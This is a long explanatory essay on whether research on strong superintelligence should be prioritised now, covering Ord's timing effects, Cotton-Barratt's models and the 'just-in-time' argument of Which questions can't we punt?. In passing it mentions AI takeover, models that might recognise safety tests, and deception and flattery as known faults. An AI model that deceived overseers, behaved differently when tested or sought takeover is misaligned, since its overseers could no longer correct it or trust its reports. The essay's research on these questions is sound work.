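# Should research on strong superintelligence be prioritised now?

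## What does it mean to research strong superintelligence now?

Strong superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans, and groups of humans working together, at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists as of December 2026, but some researchers are already trying to work out how one would behave, how people could make it safe, and which laws and institutions would still function alongside it. Others in the field, many of them worried about the same dangers, think most of this work should wait, because weaker AI will change the world first and then help with the research.

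There are more open questions about advanced AI than people to study them, so time spent researching strong superintelligence, which nobody has built, is time not spent on the models that companies will release next year, and vice versa. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on research priorities, starts from this shortage of researchers (to "punt" a question is to leave it to later people and AI systems).

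### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Strong superintelligence lies well beyond it. Transformative AI is any AI that changes civilisation on a large scale, whether or not it is superintelligent. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests possible thresholds for this in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AI might cross the threshold by becoming able to take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, by making half of all people permanently unemployable, or by doubling the global rate of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold as the one that matters for planning, because people mostly want their plans to produce results before changes of that size, which would probably disrupt anything unfinished.

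None of these terms is precisely defined, and people often use the same word for different thresholds. Some forecasters estimate when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Others estimate when it will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, or when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These milestones could arrive at quite different times. Some commentators conclude that a word like "AGI" is useless.

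Ord disagrees and explains why with an analogy. Some hikers see a mountain whose peak rises above the clouds. They bring ropes because they won't see far inside the cloud, and cameras because the view from above it will be beautiful. As they climb, a faint haze gradually thickens until they can see only eight metres ahead, and later it thins out again. Nobody can name the step at which they entered or left the cloud. Yet they were inside it at some point and above it later, and the ropes and cameras were a good idea.

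AGI covers a range of capability with blurry edges, and superintelligence lies clearly above that range. Both concepts are most useful for planning ahead, while such systems are still distant, and least useful near the boundary, where it is unclear whether a system qualifies. People already disagree about AGI. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best current systems count as AGI, and Ord, who would set the bar a bit higher, grants that the point is debatable. Strong superintelligence leaves less room for this dispute, because its definition requires a wide margin over the best human groups.

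Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This involves two problems, which are getting a system to hold a chosen aim reliably and choosing the aim. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), illustrate the second by asking what an AI instructed to follow both the US Constitution and the President's orders should do when an order may conflict with the Constitution. The first problem is more basic, because a well-chosen aim is no use in a system that does not hold it. If a misaligned system were capable enough, it might gain control over humanity's future, an outcome known as AI takeover.

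An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI doing AI research. AI systems help find better training methods, which produce more capable systems, which then do a larger share of the next round of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this could go fast because the number of AI workers could grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. They estimated in 2025 that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, those trends would let the number of AI workers grow 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year.

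As long as AI supplies only a small share of all research effort, even that growth barely affects the total. But if the trends hold until AI contributes as much as people do, one unit each, then a year later people contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has risen thirteenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate the pace, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis.

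An intelligence explosion need not run all the way to strong superintelligence. A shortage of electricity, chips or data could stop it earlier.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, which are models that carry out many-step tasks on their own, now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Since May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that its tests give no reliable readings above 16 hours. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that AI has also proved famous open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. AI does a growing share of AI research too. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*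 (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one of OpenAI's main rivals. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the assessment's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI still has clear gaps in everyday professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at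 real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### Two research projects

Suppose a team wants a theory of which training methods stay safe at any level of ability, including in systems nobody has yet designed. The team would first define the training procedure and unsafe behaviour mathematically. It would then try to prove that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to some tolerable level as training time and data grow, however capable the system becomes. Because the team has no superintelligent system to test the theory on, it would have to rely on proofs, the assumptions behind them, and experiments with weaker systems.

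A second team wants to know whether next year's model reports its own errors. It gives the model several hundred coding tasks, plants a fault in some of them, such as a missing file or a check that no correct program could pass, and counts how often the model's final report mentions that something went wrong. The team could have an answer within weeks, and the developer could act on it before release. It is unclear how much the answer would reveal about a far more capable system, since such a system might recognise the test.

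The search for a theory is direct superintelligence research because it studies strong superintelligence itself, while the error-reporting test is ordinary safety work on the systems that come before. Neither kind of work is more rigorous or serious than the other, and a method from one may help the other. Some organisations have committed themselves to direct research. In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI, introduced the researcher Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence.

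The same distinction applies outside alignment, and *Which questions can't we punt?* gives examples from law and politics. A legal scholar could design a regime under which humans and superintelligent agents live side by side, or work on rules for managing the weaker systems that come first. A political researcher could study coups that only very strong AI would make possible, or the nearer-term ways a powerful group might use AI to gain more power. The paper also describes work that doesn't fit neatly on either side. Better concepts for thinking about alignment would help research on both next year's model and superintelligence, as would understanding which pressures decide what kinds of AI system companies build and deploy. Even a question plainly about superintelligence can have a part that concerns the present, such as how soon the issue will arise.

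### What the dispute is about

Most people who argue about direct superintelligence research agree that superintelligence would matter enormously. They disagree about whether the next hour or dollar of research should go to it now, before AI greatly multiplies humanity's capacity for such work. Something can be important without being urgent. Parents expecting a baby may believe that the choice of university will matter more than the choice of pram and still spend this month choosing a pram. But if the university fund takes eighteen years to build up, some of this month's money should go into it.

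*Which questions can't we punt?* recommends work on earlier questions even where the postponed ones "ultimately seem more important". It also suggests a low-effort first attempt even at a question best left for later, partly in case the judgement about timing is wrong. So the disagreement is over how to divide effort between earlier and later questions, and the right division for a whole field need not be right for a particular person. A mathematician who is good at proofs, for example, faces different choices from a funder with a hundred applications to assess. It also matters what others are working on, because an additional researcher may achieve more on a neglected problem than on a crowded one of equal importance.

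Some people would defer most of the work, assuming that a question about superintelligence should wait unless they see a specific reason to hurry. Others would do it now because they think the research may need more time than remains, so a late start could mean having no answer when one matters most. A third group would divide the effort. Ord makes a general argument for this in the Forethought essay, saying that since nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, society should hedge against an early arrival and also support slow projects that will be useful only if it comes late. The last group doubts that strong superintelligence is coming at all, or soon enough to plan for. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, concede in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI,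 could end up only as important as the personal computer or the internet.

### The assumptions that separate the positions

*Which questions can't we punt?* favours earlier questions but allows that a focus on strong superintelligence "could be reasonable on some worldviews". A worldview here means assumptions about how quickly and smoothly AI advances, how much AI can help with research, and what matters morally.

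Speed covers two periods, the time from today to transformative AI and the time from transformative AI to strong superintelligence. Estimates of the first vary widely, and Ord's own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. The second could last months or decades. A person's view of its length can matter more for this dispute than when transformative AI arrives, because this is the period when powerful AI helpers exist but superintelligence does not.

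Continuity also has two meanings. It can describe the world around AI. *Which questions can't we punt?* assumes some continuity of this kind, in that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding big ones. The opposite would be a superintelligent system arriving in a society much like today's. Continuity can also describe the AI systems themselves, meaning that what researchers learn from a model at one level of ability still holds at the next. Society could change gradually while the behaviour of AI systems shifts abruptly, or the other way round.

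Few people doubt that AI will help somewhat with research. They disagree about when it will be able to do the difficult parts of research on superintelligence, such as choosing what to study and telling a real advance from an apparent one, and about whether people could check the result. One early challenge that *Which questions can’t we punt?* lists is making sure that AI systems help researchers instead of burying them in "convincing-seeming slop".

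The priority someone gives this research also depends on how much moral weight they give the far future. Someone who values people born ten thousand years from now as much as people alive today has strong reason to care about outcomes that later generations could never reverse, and AI takeover is an obvious candidate. Those who give more weight to the living will treat the risks from superintelligence more like other harms of the next few decades, though a takeover would harm the living too. Moral weight doesn't settle the timing, because a person who cares most about the far future may still believe that the best way to protect it this year is to test whether the next model admits its mistakes.

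## Why leave questions about superintelligence for later?

The argument for waiting predates any AI system that could help with the research. In 2014 Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project about when to do work that reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. He expected this work to take decades, and asked which parts of it are more valuable when done early and which are less valuable.

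### Ord's five effects

Ord imagines someone who spends ten years looking for ways to make self-improving AI safer. AI may turn out never to have been the biggest risk, or she may have picked an unimportant part of the problem. Mainstream AI researchers might have solved it anyway, or regulation might have achieved more. She couldn't have known any of this at the start, but she could have waited until it was known. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because people see a threat less clearly the further away it is in time. If this were the only consideration, an hour of work would always be worth more later.

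Ord lists four other considerations that favour an early start. One is course setting, which means noticing that a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. When a field trains specialists in one risk but needs generalists, less is lost if researchers notice in the second year than in the twentieth. Another consideration is self-improvement, which brings more benefit when it comes early, for the same reason that people go to university at the start of a career. Ord counts only lasting gains that need little upkeep, and he includes gains by organisations, such as becoming less likely to collapse.

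Growth is labour that produces more labour. Money invested at a few percent a year will pay for twice as much work in two or three decades. Recruiting can do far better, because recruits bring in other recruits, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting might well yield a hundred hours of work later. He expected this growth to level off once a movement had reached the people most likely to join. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart.

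The last effect is serial depth, the number of steps that must come one after another. Builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, however many of them there are. If a risk calls for a lot of deep, novel research, some of it may have to start early for the same reason. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others, and the examples he knew from business involved lead times of a couple of years at most. Some alignment theorists think their subject needs a much longer sequence of steps.

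Ord guessed that specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much. If both guesses compare early work with the same hour of later work, an early hour of recruiting is worth at least a hundred early hours of specific research. Ord did not base these numbers on a model and said that quantitative work might improve on them. He still saw a case for some early research, to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect for the subject, and to give a young movement something concrete to show. He valued such research mainly for its effects on direction and growth.

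His advice depended on a long wait. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI would arrive, enough time for a movement to grow and then turn to technical work. Forecasters now expect much shorter timelines. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that one of its forecasters had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The term means AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a narrower milestone than human-level AI, so the dates aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who spent the years after 2014 on recruitment and planned to start technical research in the 2030s may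 start too late.

Also in 2026, a curator brought the essay back on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. The curator asked whether the community had divided its effort well since 2014. Two of those who replied wanted more growth. One thought that the community still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems, and that it had several times taken people and money away from the projects that made it grow. A few comments are weak evidence, but they are a reminder that shorter timelines don't settle whether Ord's advice was wrong.

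### Bostrom, Ng and Cotton-Barratt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the same year as Ord's essay. In a passage of its last chapter headed "Philosophy with a deadline", he treats a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is only the value of having the answer sooner. *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, includes a remark that Bostrom repeats from a colleague about the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. The colleague said that winning it shows that someone was capable of doing something important and didn't do it.

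Bostrom concludes that many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait for people or machines better equipped to answer them. (This assumes that a great mathematician could do comparably good work on something urgent, which may often be false.) But he thinks AI safety can't wait, because an answer that comes after the dangerous system has been built would be useless. His priorities within the subject are close to Ord's. He puts strategic analysis and building a capable base of supporters first, and lists technical safety work among other things that might be worthwhile.

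The same notes quote Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who wanted to defer the subject. He compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might be serious in hundreds of years but that nobody can productively work on now. He said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had processed more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people. One member of the reading group found Ng's view somewhat reasonable for technical work, but objected that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to notice, while people might not notice when useful work on AI safety becomes possible, and that point might come after the work was needed.

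Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord and leaned towards the opposite view. He argued that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. If AI arrives soon, only the people already working on making it safe can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort than if it arrives late, when many others will have had time to contribute.

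He tested this by comparing an extra unit of work on two problems. In the "soon" problem, *S*, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and in the "later" problem, *L*, it arrives in the 50 years after that. He assumed that the chance of solving either problem rises by about the same amount each time the total work on it doubles. An extra hour then counts for less the more hours other people will put in, and the ratio of the two values is

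$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

where *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will prove to be (this is where nearsightedness enters), and *r* is all the work the problem will ever receive. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were that *S* was 0.22 times as likely as *L*, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that *L* would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the soon problem comes out about three times as valuable.

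That calculation leaves out the way early research attracts more researchers. In a rival model, all work on a problem produces further work and the total grows exponentially, so the value of an extra hour depends on the percentage it adds to everything done so far. The researchers' median estimate was that *L* had received three times as much past work as *S*, which makes the ratio 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and puts the later problem ahead by a factor of about 1.5. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. Individual estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 in the first calculation reverses its result. He concluded only that neither problem is ahead of the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the field might be neglecting the chance of AI coming soon.

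His "soon" period ends in 2035. Most of his colleagues thought AI was much more likely to arrive after that year than before it, and as of 2026 that view looks mistaken.

### The just-in-time argument

Eleven years later Cotton-Barratt was one of three authors of *Which questions can’t we punt?*, with Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, who posted it on 23 February 2026, and Rose Hadshar. They write about AI strategy, the study of what people should do about the arrival of advanced AI, and they call their approach "just-in-time". It has three premises:

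1. AI strategy has more open questions than people have time to work on now.
2. At some point, help from AI and wider human attention will give humanity far more capacity for this research.
3. Extra research done today could then turn out to be orders of magnitude less valuable, unless it helps someone before that point or makes the help from AI come sooner or work better.

They conclude that strategy researchers should concentrate on decisions people will have to make before the extra research capacity arrives. The 2015 paper also argued that people should do the work nobody else will be able to do, but in the newer argument the later researchers are largely AI systems. Ord's case for waiting was strongest when the threat was decades away and hard to see. The newer argument can apply over a few years, if AI multiplies research capacity quickly enough.

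The three researchers call the time before this increase the early period. For concreteness, they end it a month or two after capacity for strategic research reaches a hundred times its present level, which gives the new capacity time to produce something. They guess that this will take about 5 years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15, and describe these figures as "eyeballed". Counting from February 2026, the early period would end around early 2031, but could end as soon as summer 2027 or as late as 2041. They expect much present work to be superseded because the increase is so large. At a hundred times today's capacity, the field could match five years of its present output in about 18 days, if the work can be split up that finely.

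Nobody knows in what order AI will acquire its abilities, so it is unclear how much will happen during the early period. The period could be fairly quiet if AI becomes good at strategic research before most other things, but if that ability comes late, people may have to get through several upheavals with little help from AI.

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar think researchers should give some thought to what follows the early period, because it is hard to prepare for the next stage without some idea of it. But they propose a "foresight horizon", beyond which detailed thought is unlikely to be worth the effort. They would look ahead only to the point where the world economy is roughly a hundred times larger. That would take more than 150 years at 3% annual growth, though it could come much sooner in an intelligence explosion. Most of the change in humanity's future lies beyond that point.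 They doubt that researchers can reach trustworthy conclusions about what people should do this year by reasoning backwards from a good distant future. This is possible in principle, but the reasoning has to pass through several eras, each with a vast range of options.

They therefore disagree with people who think about the whole future first and then work on whatever will matter most in the end. They accept that some work should be done that way, and say only that more AI strategy work should follow their own approach than does now.

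### What waits and what doesn't

For questions about later stages, the three researchers put the burden of proof on whoever wants to start now. It isn't enough that a subject is important and that few people work on it. The default is to postpone, and a question gets in only if there is an active reason to think it timely. *Which questions can’t we punt?* applies this to several research areas, including these five:

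| Area | Postpone | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal regimes for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems; what legal systems do for a society and what else might do it |
| Alignment | Plans for a superintelligence that appears in a world like today's; plans for agents whose intelligence approaches some limit | Misalignment in the early period and soon after; systems safe enough to trust with harder problems; better concepts |
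| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term coups and concentrations of power; precedents and coalitions that could help later |
| Space governance | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts, coalitions and some rough scoping |
| AI welfare | Which ways of deploying AI systems are good for them; exactly how companies should respond to what the systems report about themselves | When AI systems might matter morally; provisional protections; early decisions that would be hard to undo |

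The reasons differ from row to row. On law, the three worry that nobody can say whether humans and superintelligent agents will coexist, or whether legal regimes like today's would matter if they did. They would leave space governance for later because they expect decisions about it to come naturally after the early period, when people will have much more AI advice. Their advice on AI welfare assumes that large numbers of AI systems with morally important interests won't exist in the very near term. They acknowledge that the sorting depends on background views they don't defend, so a reader with other views could accept all three premises and still move questions from one column to the other.

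Even people at the same organisation may find questions that need early attention within a subject that can otherwise wait. In October 2026, Forethought published an article on whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of outer space. If so, this question of space governance could become urgent well before anyone is dividing up galaxies.

The alignment row is the hardest to apply. A theorist's work on proving that a training method stays safe at any level of ability could plausibly go in either of two columns. It resembles a plan for intelligence in the limit, which belongs in the middle column, but the proof would also need a precise definition of unsafe behaviour, and a good definition would count as a better concept.

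Three kinds of work are exceptions to the default of leaving questions for later. One is checking whether an issue will arise in the early period, which is nearly always worth doing. For instance, the three researchers don't expect people to make deals with AI systems for safety that early, but they still think someone should check whether systems capable of making deals will appear before people want to make them.

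Foundational concepts are also exempt, partly because AI might become good at strategic research within an existing set of concepts before it can invent better ones. Human work on concepts would then stay useful for longer and make the AI labour more productive. Within alignment, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, similarly separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI. One of the foundational questions on the 2026 list is how entities of vastly different sizes and abilities could live together in healthy ways. The answer might not matter until late, but reaching it could take so many successive steps that people should begin now. This is an example of Ord's serial depth, and it is hard to reconcile with a general rule of postponing late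 questions.

The remaining exception is a small first attempt at a question that seems safe to leave for later. The three researchers don't say how small it should be, and a few weeks of one person's time would be a very different hedge from a tenth of the field's budget.

### Will smaller changes come first?

The argument works only if the extra research capacity arrives before superintelligence does. The expectation that it will rests on the assumption that smaller transformations usually come first. The argument allows for one exception, a very hard takeoff, in which AI goes from limited ability to superintelligence so fast that the early period doesn't end first. It doesn't specify which worldviews would make a direct focus on strong superintelligence reasonable, but belief in a very hard takeoff is an obvious candidate.

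Some recent evidence makes a fast transition look more likely. In November 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that people who shorten their timelines because of recent findings should also consider an intelligence explosion more likely. A joint statement on the prospect of automated AI research warns of "a real risk" that progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reproduced the statement, which is associated with the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others.

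A fast transition doesn't by itself refute the premise. Small changes could still come before large ones in a transition that takes a year, and if the hundredfold increase came even two months before superintelligence, researchers could do more in those months than in sixteen years at today's rate. The order in which AI gains abilities seems a bigger problem for the argument. AI could learn to improve AI well before it can do good strategic or conceptual research. Carlsmith considers a version of this problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where AI systems able to automate science broadly might come too late in an intelligence explosion, after researchers have lost much of the time they needed for alignment.

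AI's successes in alignment research so far are good news, but they also fit that concern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best training methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could score each attempt because public benchmarks already existed for these faults, and much of the research that people propose to defer has no such score.

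People who work on superintelligence because it might arrive early should study that case in particular. *Which questions can't we punt?* points out that the scenarios in which an issue arises early may be quite unlike the ones people usually imagine. For example, a theory that takes forty years to develop would be little use if superintelligence appeared in 2028.

### Who takes up a deferred question?

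The argument also assumes that someone will return to the questions researchers put off. A hundredfold increase in capacity makes this possible, but the people who control the AI systems will decide how to use them, and they may want faster AI progress, better products or an advantage over a rival. The joint statement that Clark reproduces describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down unilaterally. A company under that pressure might have plenty of AI labour for safety research but be unwilling to wait for the results.

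There are reasons for optimism. Carlsmith notes that companies will put a lot of effort into making AI's work easier to check where the difficulty of checking it holds back commercially valuable automation. Some of that effort should help safety research too, although he thinks alignment work may be unusually hard to evaluate. Vaintrob and her co-authors count research that speeds up or improves AI's help with strategy as timely. Anyone worried that a question will be neglected can work on that problem now, by building tools or by finding people who will insist on an answer.

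However, they expect many people to be slow to follow strategic advice from AI, especially in the early period, and give this as a reason to build support for certain ideas now. The same concern applies to the questions they postpone. If an AI system works out a good plan for governing superintelligence, but no government trusts the system enough to read it, the increase in capacity has achieved very little. People could also trust AI research too much. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the AI systems doing it aren't trying to deceive anyone. People would then believe they had dealt with the deferred question when they hadn't.

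There is also no natural moment to stop deferring. As the three researchers themselves observe, waiting will keep bringing more and better research labour even deep into an intelligence explosion, so each group will have the same reason to wait as the last one. The critic of Ng's Mars comparison in *Superintelligence 29* suggested that people who think a problem isn't urgent could say in advance what would change their minds, such as AI passing a particular test or surveyed experts bringing their forecasts within a certain number of years. Making that commitment publicly would take little effort, and it would make it harder to keep postponing a question until it was too late.

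The risk of neglect varies across the rows of the table. Governments and launch companies have interests in space and will argue over it whether or not researchers prepare them. AI systems that can suffer, if there ever are any, may have no one with money or votes to speak for them. Alignment is in between, since developers want systems that do as they intend but may settle for a solution that is only good enough to sell. How much a researcher should discount work on any of these problems today depends on how likely others are to do it properly in time, which for most of them is well short of certain.

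## How much does expected help from AI lower the value of research done today?

Ord put numbers on this discount in a comment on the EA Forum version of *Which questions can't we punt?*. He accepted that the case for waiting works for any question certain to receive more than a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the answer. But he was uncertain that many questions would receive that much, and thought this uncertainty weakened the argument a good deal. In the replies that followed, Ord and Cotton-Barratt endorsed each other's arithmetic but disagreed about how likely the extra work is and whether a discount is the best way to think about the problem.

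### The size of the discount

Ord imagines a question about a late stage of the AI transition, with two equally likely futures. In one, later researchers and their AI systems do over a hundred times as much work on it as today's researchers could, so an hour spent on it now has less than 1% of the value it would have without their help. In the other, nobody adds much and the hour keeps its full value. Averaged over the two futures, the hour keeps about half its value. The second future could happen if the intelligence explosion takes place inside a company that doesn't do this kind of research, if the research needs abilities that AI acquires late, or if people need the answer sooner than they expected.

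If *p* is the chance that the hundredfold effort arrives in time, present work keeps roughly this share of its value:

$$(1-p)+\frac{p}{100}$$

The second term never exceeds 0.01, so the share is close to the chance that help doesn't come.

| Chance of timely help (*p*) | Share of value kept | Advantage a late project needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | none |
| 50% | 0.505 | 2 times |
| 67% | 0.337 | 3 times |
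| 90% | 0.109 | 9 times |
| 99% | 0.020 | 50 times |
| 100% | 0.010 | 100 times |

The right-hand column shows how much more valuable a late project must be, before the discount, to match an early-period project that finishes too soon for later help to affect its value.

Suppose that research on a theory of safe training methods would be worth 3 units if no help from AI ever came, and that testing whether next year's model reports its own errors is worth 1 (both figures are invented). At *p* = 50%, the theory is worth 3 × 0.505, or about 1.5 units, which is still more than the test. At 80%, it is worth about 0.6, which is less. The two are equal when 3 × (1 − 0.99*p*) = 1, or when *p* is about 67%.

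A threefold gap is plausible. Ord thinks the value of one person's work varies so much between topics that the best project in one category is quite often more than twice as good as the best in another. For a mathematician who is good at proofs and bad at running experiments, the gap could be much more than threefold.

This is why Ord says that a question's timing should be an important factor in choosing what to work on, but not a filter that removes the question before anyone asks how valuable it is. *Which questions can't we punt?* comes close to using timing as a filter when it recommends "ruthlessly excluding questions which can be excluded" and makes postponement the default for late-stage issues. In Ord's arithmetic, timing is one factor to be multiplied by others, such as the question's importance and how well it suits the researcher. Even if help were certain to come, a project more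 than a hundred times as valuable as the alternative would still be the better choice.

Applying a filter does take much less time than estimating *p* and a value for every candidate project. When *p* is 99%, the two approaches give nearly the same answers, since few projects have a fiftyfold advantage. They differ most over a late question that is several times better than the alternatives but isn't especially urgent, which the default rule would postpone and Ord's calculation would often keep.

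### Dividing a field's effort

A single researcher choosing between two projects can take the better one, but the several hundred people in a field shouldn't all make the same choice, because the first few people on a topic usually achieve more than the next few. To allow for this, Ord assumes logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt did in his first 2015 calculation. Each doubling of the total work on a topic then adds the same value, so an extra hour is worth half as much on a topic that has already had twice as many hours.

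Suppose two topics are equally important, and that large-scale help will certainly come too late for one of them but has a chance *p* of arriving in time for the other. If the field spends *a* hours on the first and *b* on the second, an extra hour is worth 1/*a* on the first and about (1 − *p*)/*b* on the second, leaving out the small remainder. The best division makes these equal, because otherwise the field could gain by moving an hour from one topic to the other:

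$$\frac{1}{a}=\frac{1-p}{b}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{b}{a}=1-p$$

At *p* = 50%, the field should spend two hours on the early topic for every hour on the late one. At 90%, the ratio is ten to one, which still leaves the late topic about 9% of the total. The ratio also scales with importance. If the late topic matters three times as much as the early one, it should get 60% of the effort at *p* = 50% and about 23% at *p* = 90%.

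*Which questions can’t we punt?* recommends a low-effort first attempt at postponed questions, as a hedge. Ord thinks his result supports more work than that, especially on topics that look more important or easier to make progress on.

The result applies to all the work a topic gets before the help arrives, including work already done, and not just to next year's budget. If a field has spent 40 person-years on a late topic and 20 on an equally important early one, and has 30 more to allocate, the ideal totals at *p* = 50% are 30 for the late topic and 60 for the early one. The late topic has already had more than its share, so all the new effort should go to the early one. If the field had instead spent 40 person-years on the early topic and none on the late one, its next 20 should all go to the late one.

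The reliability of this analysis depends on its assumption of logarithmic returns. In a separate forum discussion, Cotton-Barratt defended the assumption as a good starting point for research and other problems where nobody yet knows what the best solution looks like. It has a theoretical justification where success comes from many small contributions. He trusts it less where people understand the available interventions well and care mainly about their direct effects. The assumption also makes rough estimates easier. Few people could say what an extra $100,000 would achieve in a field that spends $50 million a year, but they may have some idea of what doubling the field would achieve. Under logarithmic returns, the extra $100,000 would achieve about 0.3% as much as the doubling.

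Some direct superintelligence research doesn't fit the assumption well. A proof that a training method is safe may be worth little until someone finishes it, so a field that spreads its theorists thinly over five proofs could end up with none. In that case, it would do better to staff one proof properly or leave all five for later.

### Partial help

Ord warned that assuming either overwhelming help or none might be affecting his result, and said he wasn't sure how best to relax that assumption. One possible way is to assume logarithmic returns. Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt made the calculation below, which extends their exchange.

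Suppose people today put *b* hours into a question, and later researchers and AI systems put in *L* times as many before the answer is needed. An extra hour today then adds to a total of *b* + *Lb* hours instead of *b*, so the share of its value that it keeps is

$$\frac{1/(b+Lb)}{1/b}=\frac{1}{1+L}$$

If later work equals present work, the share is a half. If later work is ten times as large, the share is 9%, and at a hundred times it is just under 1%, in line with Ord's figure. Most of the loss has therefore occurred by the time later work is ten times as large as present work.

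Accounting for moderate help from AI can make deferral look much better than it does in Ord's example. Suppose that in the worse of his two futures, AI lets people do ten times as much work instead of giving them no help. Present work then keeps about 5% of its value on average, compared with 50% in Ord's simpler version. Anyone using his formula should be careful not to count moderate help as no help.

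The opposite mistake is to put an average forecast of *L* into the formula. If *L* is equally likely to be 0, 1, 10 or 100, its average is about 28, which suggests that present work keeps 3.5% of its value. Averaging the share of value kept in each case gives 40%, and more than half of that comes from the case where no help arrives. Raising the most optimistic case from a hundredfold to a millionfold barely changes the answer, while raising the chance of almost no help from 5% to 25% changes it far more.

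The calculation assumes that the amount of later work doesn't depend on what people do now. In the rival model from Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper, work on a problem produces further work, so an extra hour today would bring *L* more hours later and lose none of its value. Most questions probably fall somewhere between the two models. One reader of *Which questions can’t we punt?* suggested that early work could improve later work even without attracting more of it, because doing part of a question yourself shows you what good work on it looks like. That helps you automate the rest, much as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do.

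Another reader pointed out that strategy consists almost entirely of thinking, while other kinds of preparation have delays that thinking can't remove. Monitoring for biological threats needs equipment and people in place, and coalitions take time to build, so a hundredfold increase in thinking might mean only a small *L* for such work. *L* should also count only sound work, since a large volume of the misleading research that Bowkis and colleagues warn about would not replace a smaller amount done well.

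### Planning for a future without help

Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord's mathematics but was sceptical of discounting a project's value by the chance that help arrives. If present work on a late question matters mainly in futures where AI help doesn't arrive, he argued, researchers may need to plan for those futures explicitly. The best project for those futures may differ from the one researchers would have chosen if they had ignored AI help.

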